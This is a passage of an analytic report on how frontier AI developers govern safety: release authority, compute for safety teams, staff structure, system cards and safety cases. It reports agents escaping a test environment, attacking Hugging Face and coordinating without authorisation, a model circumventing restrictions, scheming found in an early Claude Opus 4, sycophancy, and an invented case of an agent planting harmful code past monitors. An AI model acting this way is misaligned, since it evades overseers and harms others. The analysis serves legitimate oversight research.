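| xAI | 16% | Not defined | No advisory, audit or oversight body |
| Meta | 15% | A leadership team | No stated power for the board over releases |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | An "appropriate governance function" | Unclear who can halt a release independently of executives |

The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, and the third replaced their names with the less specific phrase in the table. The councils may well still exist and do the same work. But a researcher at the company who wanted to stop a release could no longer learn from the public framework which body to go to, and outsiders can't check whether the right people approved the release.

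Like the study's other scores, these are based on documents, so a company with a vague framework might have a powerful risk committee that it never mentions.

### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a board committee, with very different powers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews test results and planned safeguards for severe risks and recommends what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company 90% for this group as a source of advice but only 50% for its ability to challenge management. Under the company's framework, leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

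Removing leaders' power to override the advisory group would give the group a veto. Its members are employees, and they might become more reluctant to recommend delay if their recommendation were final. Requiring leaders to explain every override to the board in writing would be a smaller change and might achieve a good part of the benefit.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of its board. Under the framework, it can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee kept its role in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. Under terms negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee sits within the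 foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the framework's thresholds.

Formally, this gives people outside the management a veto. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer. At the time of the restructuring, though, nearly all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so Kolter was more clearly independent of the company than the foundation's board was.

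### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company.

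The filing also creates a single founders' share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders therefore have little influence over Anthropic. If most of the founders can't agree, however, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

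This protects the company from outside investors who might want faster releases, but it does much less to restrain the founders, two of whom are the chief executive and the board chair.

#### How the trust could stop a model

In principle, the trustees could stop a release by persuading the directors they elected, who could outvote the rest of the board and instruct the chief executive. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them. This takes several steps and only works if the trustees learn of the problem in time. Under the policy in force before February 2026, Anthropic sent the trust its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article published in German by Bilanz, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but calls the trust opaque.

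The trust can lose its board majority through an ordinary vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seven board seats as they stood in early October, before the filing. The trust had the right to fill four, but one was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, and so would have decided whether to release a model if the board had split along those lines.

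Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees are to receive shares that vote only on certain matters. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see all the conditions under which someone could change or dissolve the trust.

Mowshowitz also calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All have experience of weighing evidence or running large institutions, but none comes from AI safety research. They may not need that background, since judges rule on medical evidence without being doctors. But judges hear from both sides, and the trustees will need someone other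 than Anthropic's executives to tell them when a test result is bad.

### Does independent authority make findings count?

The argument for independent authority rests on incentives. A safety finding is usually bad for the product team, and the executive who decides how to respond is also responsible for growth and launch dates. Even an honest executive will tend to ask for more proof of a danger than of a benefit. Somebody whose job and pay don't depend on the launch would probably weigh the two more evenly. The GPT-4o case fits this account because OpenAI gave good results from users more weight than its testers' doubts. Grok's image editor also fits, because xAI rated the risk of sexual deepfakes as low before a launch that was expected to bring in users.

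But formal independence is of little use to a board of directors that doesn't know what the company is doing. In late 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new uses of their models. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested the unreleased model in India without the joint board's approval, and the directors learned of this from an employee in a hallway. A routine governance audit like those Gomez and colleagues describe could have found both problems.

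#### The board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had about as much formal authority as a board can have. It controlled the company, had no duty to investors, and most of its members held no shares. On 17 November it removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after the board removed him, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

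The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman is weaker evidence than people often suggest that a safety board can't stop a frontier developer. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors were also trying to replace a popular chief executive and gave little public explanation. Employees might have accepted a much smaller step, such as delaying one model for a month because of a specific test result.

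The crisis shows that people without formal power over a board can still overrule it. Staff who could leave for a rival, and a partner ready to hire them, together had an effective veto over the board. Anthropic's filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, makes something like that veto official by letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. A board or trust that wants to stop a model therefore needs both the votes and support among the people who build it.

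#### The case for letting executives decide

Many people in the industry would argue that executives should have the final say because they know the product, understand what a delay would cost, and can act quickly. If one person decides, everyone also knows whom to blame. A safety committee may be too cautious, since people will blame it for a harmful release but rarely for a useful model that came out three months late.

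Letting executives decide, with good advice, will probably work reasonably well for an ordinary update, whose faults show up quickly and which the company can withdraw. Executives at OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within five days of the start of its release, and a committee of part-time directors would be unlikely to do it faster.

 

The argument is weaker for irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights, and for harms to people who aren't customers. It also assumes that executives know the product best. In the GPT-4o case, the testers had spent the most time with the new model, but the decision went against them.

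### Cases in which someone delayed a model

Most publicly known delays came from executives or governments. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a set of downloadable OpenAI models, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the models on 5 August. More recently, it paused access to its long-horizon model after the model got around restrictions during internal use.

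In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system. In June the company's own process allowed the public release of Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, but the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension within days on national security grounds, as the Future of Life Institute recounts.

Delays by a company's own safety body are harder to document, because these bodies meet in private. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that OpenAI's committee could request a delay until the company had put certain safeguards in place, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, then head of Microsoft's research labs, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's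 work. His is an insider's account and concerns customers, not models, but it suggests that purely advisory bodies can influence decisions when executives want to listen.

A committee that can veto releases is better judged by what changed between a team's first request and the release, such as extra tests, new safeguards or a later date, than by how many vetoes it issued. If product teams expect the committee to refuse an unsafe model, they will fix the problems before they ask, so an effective committee may refuse no more models than a useless one. A company could publish much of the information about these changes without revealing anything sensitive about the model.

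Decision rights are even less settled for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that developers should be able to slow or stop work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. All three would require rivals in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone can verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

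## Staff, computing power and access to models

A safety committee can require a test before a release, but the testers need time, chips to run the model on, a copy of the model to be released, and help from the engineers who trained it. Without these, the results arrive after the launch or apply to an older model.

Computing power, or compute, is mostly time on specialised chips. Safety researchers use it to train experimental models, test finished ones with thousands of attacks and run monitors. Product teams want the same chips, so managers can easily see what they give up by allocating some to safety.

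Access to the newest models matters because the most worrying behaviour may first appear in a model that only a few employees can use. Contact with the people who train these models matters mostly because some methods have to be in place before training begins.

### The Superalignment pledge

The best-known promise of resources for safety research is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team that aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

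OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fixed the amount at the July 2023 level while the company was growing fast, although people often remember the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. OpenAI also didn't specify how much would arrive each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

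An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, averaged 200,000 over the following year, and doubled that average each year after.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for the effort in the first year | Share of all chips in the first year | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20,000 | 10% | 2.7% |
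| 5% every year | 5,000 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In it, four people who worked on or closely with the team say it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher says most of this was on the oldest chips. Using the invented numbers, that share is far below what the first reading of the pledge requires and somewhat below what the second requires, but more than the third requires. OpenAI could have met the literal terms of its pledge while giving the team almost nothing until 2027.

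#### How the team lost the argument over chips

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its share of computing power never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers with new projects could ask for extra capacity in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The *New Yorker* reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she said the commitment had never been realistic.

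Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about compute. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Either way, the team's resources depended on one person's standing, which is less reliable than a budget.

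Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Saunders (2024), a former member, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they weren't neutral because they had lost a fight over budget. But Leike and Saunders said much the same under their own names. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, though it disputes that it reserved the better chips for profitable work.

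The shortage's practical effect on safety is less clear. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and a source told Kahn that more ambitious ideas had to wait for compute. Most of this work was for future systems. What happened to the pledge is therefore good evidence that a company can leave safety research short of compute, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have applied the results.

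#### What OpenAI says it promised

In a summer 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, several US senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research and, if it wouldn't, what percentage it was dedicating. NDTV reports that OpenAI said it would uphold its 20% promise over multiple years. Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

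The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But the compute was for one problem, controlling AI systems smarter than people. "Safety efforts" could include the filters on ChatGPT, which OpenAI would presumably have run anyway. OpenAI has not published the accounts that would settle the matter. The four-year period ends in July 2027.

### Separate teams and embedded staff

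A separate safety team has its own leader and research plan, and does not have to release products. Its members can spend a year on a problem that no current product has, and can report bad news without delaying their own project. But product teams can easily ignore them, and the company can dissolve the team quickly.

Embedded safety staff work in the group that trains or ships the model and report to the head of that group. They hear about decisions early and can change the code themselves. But they also share the group's deadlines, and the person who decides their promotions wants to launch on time.

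The launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed both weaknesses. OpenAI had not brought its research on emotional reliance into the launch process, and it did not delay the launch when its testers were uneasy.

Since 2024 OpenAI has mostly moved towards embedding.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment | OpenAI set it up as a separate team |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned about 25 people |
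| 2024 | AGI Readiness, which studied preparation for human-level AI | OpenAI disbanded it |
| August 2025 | Model Behavior, which shaped how models treat users | About 14 researchers joined the larger Post Training team |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | They began reporting to a vice president of research and safety |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | Senior staff in existing teams took over its work by subject |

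OpenAI's August 2025 reorganization is the clearest example of embedding. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, the Model Behavior team now reports to the head of the group that improves models after their first training. This makes sense for people who worry about flattery, because flattery largely comes from this later training. But it also means that their manager is responsible for the model they may want to criticise.

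OpenAI's reason for merging safety into research in July 2026 was speed. In a memo that WIRED saw, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". A separate team's safety tests are not much use if they finish after the model ships. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reports to Mia Glaese, the new vice president, who is now responsible for both safety tests and the research projects they could delay.

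Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had been research-focused, with frequent talk of safety, and became "more like a product-focused organization", NeuronFeed reports. A company with hundreds of millions of users would probably become more product-focused however it arranged its safety staff.

#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

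*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI shut down its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain.

In both accounts, senior people are responsible for different subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether a team still exists. Constantin thinks the important change is that no single team has the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has it.

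Risks that span several subjects can be missed when each subject has its own lead. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used hacking skills, but they also got out of a test environment and worked together in ways nobody had authorised. A cybersecurity lead might reasonably study the hacking and leave the rest to a colleague, who might assume that the cybersecurity lead was handling all of it. A single head of safety can prevent this, if that person has time to check.

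No good public evidence yet shows whether the merger made OpenAI's safety work better or worse. The company greatly expanded its monitoring between July and November 2026, so the new structure at least didn't prevent it from putting a safety method into use. But the expansion followed a public disaster, when almost any structure would have led to more monitoring.

#### Keeping some of each

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba Cloud with two layers of safety staff, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and another in the company's security team. It still gave the company a D− overall, so this arrangement is not enough by itself. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

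Embedding safety researchers in product teams seems best for methods that have to run every day, such as filters and monitors, because the people who keep a system running can also maintain its safeguards. Tests that might stop a release are better run by a separate team. In either case, a team's budget may matter more than its place in the organisation. Superalignment was a separate team but had no chips of its own. It drew on the same pool as everyone else, and the executives who divided up that pool had products to launch, so being separate made the team easier to leave out.

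### How many people and how much compute

No leading developer publishes a current, checkable figure for its safety staff, its spending on safety, or the share of compute that safety research receives. The available figures are outsiders' estimates or former employees' recollections.

Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but calls the underlying numbers a rough estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count covers only one kind of safety work and is now more than two years old.

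Even an official count of safety staff would need a definition of safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes is improving both safety and the product, and a company that wanted to look careful could count every such engineer. Figures for safety compute would need a definition for the same reason. A more useful disclosure would list what the safety teams asked for and what they received. Outsiders learned more about the Superalignment team's position from Kahn's report of its refused requests than from OpenAI's 20% compute pledge.

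### Ten people in a hurried company

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of the safety research group Redwood Research asks what safety staff could do if they had to assume that their company would give them very little. He starts with the standard a careful developer might set, such as a chance below 1% that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and thinks competition will probably keep many developers from meeting it. He then imagines a much worse company that is rushed and not very competent at safety. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its models will pursue aims of their own, although ten of its employees do.

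The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The company lets people build what they like, so the ten can put safety measures in place without winning a debate first.
2. They have little influence, so they survive only while leaving them alone is easier than firing them.
3. Their measures must therefore be cheap. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's compute.
4. The measures must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will undo anything that makes their own work harder.
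5. So the measures that last will be ones whose complexity stays inside the small team.

Shlegeris thinks that ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially if they were really thoughtful, and that ten is much better than none.

#### The objection that even this is generous

Several commenters thought that Shlegeris had given the ten people too much computing power. The one who had argued for 3% explained that ten people among 1,000 researchers would naively get 1%, but might get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring, would look reasonable to anyone. Another, who drew on experience at Google, lowered the same 1% to about 0.3%, because the ten wouldn't need huge training runs and the company is assumed to think their work less useful than everyone else's.

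That commenter objected mainly to the fourth step, arguing that there are "approximately zero useful things" one can do without making someone else's work harder. Production systems are complicated, and even asking a colleague how one works takes up the colleague's time. Others added that the company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important project into a small trusted group that excludes the ten. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most, but accepted that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

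The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports what the commenters said about compute. The team had about 25 people, a cofounder in charge and a public promise of computing power, but it reportedly got 1% to 2% of the company's total. A team of ten without those advantages would be unlikely to get even 3%.

The Google commenter allowed one exception on burdens, for monitoring of internal use that checks records afterwards without making anyone wait. OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's coding agents suggests that companies will accept this on a large scale. But OpenAI has far more than ten people working on safety, so this only partly tests the argument.

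#### Which research is worth doing

If Shlegeris is even roughly right, researchers should care a great deal about how much compute their methods use. For example, the compute overhead of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1%. If the ten used their whole allowance on such a filter, and all the company's compute went to running models, the share of that use they could cover would be their allowance divided by the filter's overhead.

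| Share of compute the ten receive | Coverage with the 23.7% filter | Coverage with the 1% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13% | All |
| 1% | 4% | All |
| 0.3% | 1% | 30% |

With the older filter, the disagreement between 3% and 0.3% hardly matters, because the ten can't protect most of the company's systems in either case. With the newer one, even the pessimist's budget covers almost a third. So research that makes a method 20 times cheaper can do more for a team like this than tripling its budget. (A filter that wrongly refuses requests would still annoy the product team, however little compute it used.)

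Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the usefulness that a developer will sacrifice for safety as a budget. As with the alignment tax, people who want more safety can find safety measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. Shlegeris's advice is mainly about the first approach, which makes sense for people who don't expect to persuade developers often.

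He also recommends research that other companies can use. If the most advanced company is careless, a more careful trailing rival may do more good by developing methods the leader can easily adopt than by making its own models safer. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, safety staff at the careless ones should concentrate on protecting their own company's systems and leave general research to others.

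Superalignment's plan was expensive and needed many teams to cooperate, so it would fail every one of Shlegeris's tests. If controlling very capable AI turns out to require a plan like that, a field that has worked only on inexpensive measures won't have one ready. Shlegeris argues for more work on the pessimistic case, but doesn't suggest giving up on the others.

### Researchers outside the companies

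Shlegeris expects many more people worried about catastrophic risk to be outside a careless company than inside it. How much the outsiders can help depends on what they can access.

Most outsiders have the same access as customers. They can send a model requests and read its answers, but they can't switch off its filters or look at its internal workings. Downloadable models allow much more, but they are less capable than the best closed ones. A few organisations get to test models before release. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a varied set of outside testers. Mowshowitz reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that the company intends to go further and host evaluators internally. Those evaluators could learn about a training run before it starts, which they couldn't do with customer access.

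#### Protection for good-faith testing

Testing a safeguard means trying to get past it, which companies' terms of use usually forbid. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for testing (a technical safe harbour).

A promise not to close researchers' accounts may matter more from day to day than a promise not to sue them. Lawsuits against researchers are rare, but an automatic system can close an account in the middle of a study because the user asked for malware, with no information that the user works at a university. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate, through lawsuits or account closures, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. This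 helps evaluators whom a company has already given access more than it helps a graduate student who finds a flaw by chance.

Bug bounties give outside researchers another way to access models. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's programme covers catastrophic risks. But the company decides which flaws count, so a researcher who studies other flaws may earn nothing and have no protection.

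#### Whether companies report back

Only the developer can find out whether an outside researcher's method works on its newest model. If the developer tries the method, finds that it fails and doesn't tell the researcher, the researcher may spend another two years improving it.

Developers sometimes publish results of this kind. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models and released the findings. But no public record lists which outside methods the companies have tried, and the Future of Life Institute's index has no indicator devoted to the question. If a company tries 20 published methods and announces the five that worked, outsiders can't tell whether the other 15 failed or were never tried.

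OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share the results of its Superalignment work broadly, and that it considered making other companies' models safer an important part of that work. Reporting failures would be an easy way to do this. A short note reporting that a method stopped working above a certain model size would take little compute and reveal little to a competitor.

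## Documentation

Test results, safeguards and failures can influence only the people who know about them, and most of those people learn about them through documentation. Four kinds of record matter most in AI safety, and they differ in how readers can use them.

- From a **system card**, which a developer publishes with a model, a reader can learn what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it put in place.
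- From a **risk report**, a reader can learn how dangerous the developer thinks its models are overall.
- With a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, a reader can check the reasoning and object to a particular step.
- From an **incident record**, an account of something that went wrong, a reader can learn what to fix, even at a different company.

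Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and publishes its risk reports separately, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These kinds of document overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the chance that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would lead to a catastrophe, and its argument was much like a safety case. It also included reviews by an internal team and by METR. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October, five months after the model's release. The delay did no harm because no decision depended on the pilot, but a report meant to inform a release would have to be finished much faster.

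Documentation differs from transparency, which is how much outsiders can see. A security team may keep excellent records of every weakness in a filter and be right to hide them, because attackers would read them. A company can also publish a hundred pages that don't help readers make decisions.

### What a decision-maker needs to see

A manager who hears only that a model "passed the biology tests" can't tell whether the result is a reason to delay the release. To judge that, she needs to know what the testers measured, which version of the model they used, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and how uncertain the result is.

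One trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) shows how much these details matter. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed.

| Group | Average score for the plan | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
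| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk, and that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The headline figure for Opus 4 was in the acceptable range. But the scores for Opus 4 and for the internet-only group each had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true scores were 50% and 38%, the factor would be 1.3, and if they were 76% and 12%, it would be 6.3.

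Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out the danger, so it released Opus 4 under the stricter standard that had prompted its bioweapons filters and left Sonnet 4 under the older one. In *Claude 4 You*, thezvi agreed that if a company might need such safeguards soon, it needs them now.

An executive who had seen only "2.5, limit 2.8" would probably have made a different decision. But this was one of several biology tests, so it didn't determine the decision alone. The card came out with the model, after the decision, so Anthropic's executives must have relied on internal documents. Outsiders can see from the card that the finding is consistent with the decision, but not how much it influenced the decision.

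### How good the published records are

Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

Part of this fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, all of them low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. But scores also fell sharply for several companies already in the index. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral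 37. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

Wan and colleagues' most useful findings for safety concern tests. Companies usually publish their scores but often give too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. The study also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it has memorized the answers, and readers can't correct for this without knowing the overlap.

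A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it isn't a frontier developer. The frontier companies mostly scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The Future of Life Institute rated the leading companies more favorably, giving Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. Its grade also covers public policy positions and voluntary commitments, which can be good even when a company's test reports lack detail.

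#### Cards that arrive late or not at all

A model card published weeks after the model's release can't help customers decide whether to start using the model, or outside researchers decide what to check first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. According to the SaferAI study, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card.

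OpenAI's reason is defensible, since writing a full card for every minor model would take time away from testing the dangerous ones. But the developer then decides which models count as minor, and a reader can't check that decision without the test results the card would have contained.

#### Which version the testers had

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so outside testers often work on an early version. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and wrote that it had largely fixed the problem in later versions. Someone who knew only that "Apollo tested Opus 4" might assume that Apollo had tested the released version, and be alarmed or reassured by a finding that didn't cover it.

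Meta caused similar confusion in April 2025, when it advertised a high position on a popular chatbot ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model. The ranked version was experimental and tuned for conversation, and the version people could download did much worse. The ranking measured how much people liked the answers, not how safe the model was, but a safety score can mislead in the same way.

Even a careful system card can contain mistakes. According to the change log for the Opus 4 card, Anthropic corrected wrong results for one coding test on 2 September 2025, though it had published the right numbers on 5 August in an addendum for a later model. Anyone who relied on the original card between those dates had the wrong numbers, but the change log at least lets readers discover this.

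### A small safety case

System cards mostly contain results, and readers have to work out what those results imply. In a safety case, the author writes out that reasoning. *MASSC Issue 3*, a Military Aviation Authority manual for people who write safety cases for British military aircraft, explains the usual structure of claim, argument and evidence.

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use an AI agent on the code that trains its models. The following safety case is invented.

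1. **Claim.** If the agent tried to plant a harmful change in this code, the company would catch at least 95% of such changes before they took effect.
2. **Argument.** Every change goes first to an automatic monitor and then to a human reviewer. A harmful change takes effect only if both miss it.
3. **Evidence.** Staff planted 200 harmful changes as a test. The monitor missed 20 of them, or 10%. In a separate test, reviewers missed 30%. Access logs show that no change reached the code by any other route.

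The two tests suggest that 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of harmful changes would get through, so the company would catch 97% and the claim would hold.

A sceptical reader can now see that the multiplication works only if the monitor and the reviewers miss different things. If the same subtle changes fool both, more will get through. So she asks the company to give reviewers only the 20 changes that the monitor missed. They miss 12, so 12 of the 200 changes, or 6%, get through, and the company catches only 94%. The claim fails, and the company has to improve the monitor, restrict the agent or defend a lower target.

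Every test result in the original safety case was correct. The mistake was in the step from the results to the claim, which a system card would normally leave out. (The reader could go further and ask whether a capable agent would plant subtler changes than the staff did. That is harder to answer, and no amount of tidy documentation will answer it.)

### Are AI safety cases real safety cases?

British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, and other industries followed. Since 2024 AI researchers have published sketches of safety cases for frontier models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the practice. All three work at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases.

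One complaint is that the argument connecting evidence to a claim is missing. In a published template, for example, researchers support the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence and never explain why the evidence is enough. The invented example would have the same fault if the company had concluded "safe" from its test results without stating that both checks must fail.

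In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI researchers mostly write theirs for deployment, and in effect argue that a model is safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made particular decisions throughout its development, and not just because planes don't crash in tests. An AI safety case on their model would cover, for example, whether the developer removed material on weapons from the training data.

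They also argue that a more dangerous model needs a safer organisation around it, and so reject a suggestion in earlier work that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems.

The timing complaint is a good one, because some methods can only be used early, and by release it is too late to choose them. A record of such choices would also take little effort to keep. But the comparison with engines is limited. Engineers can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so AI developers have to base their arguments almost entirely on tests. The York group's own sketch for weapons knowledge has the same problem. It starts with training on human feedback, which the group concedes is imperfect, and then adds further guardrails, but it doesn't estimate how much risk remains. Filling this gap will take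 research, though better safety cases would make it easier to see.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more basic objection. He argues that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that companies should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will usually manage to do so. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They accept, though, that a badly done one becomes "paper safety", a form people fill in to approve a decision they have already made. The best-known example comes from an industry with decades of practice in writing safety cases.

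### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger began with design decisions made from the 1960s onwards.

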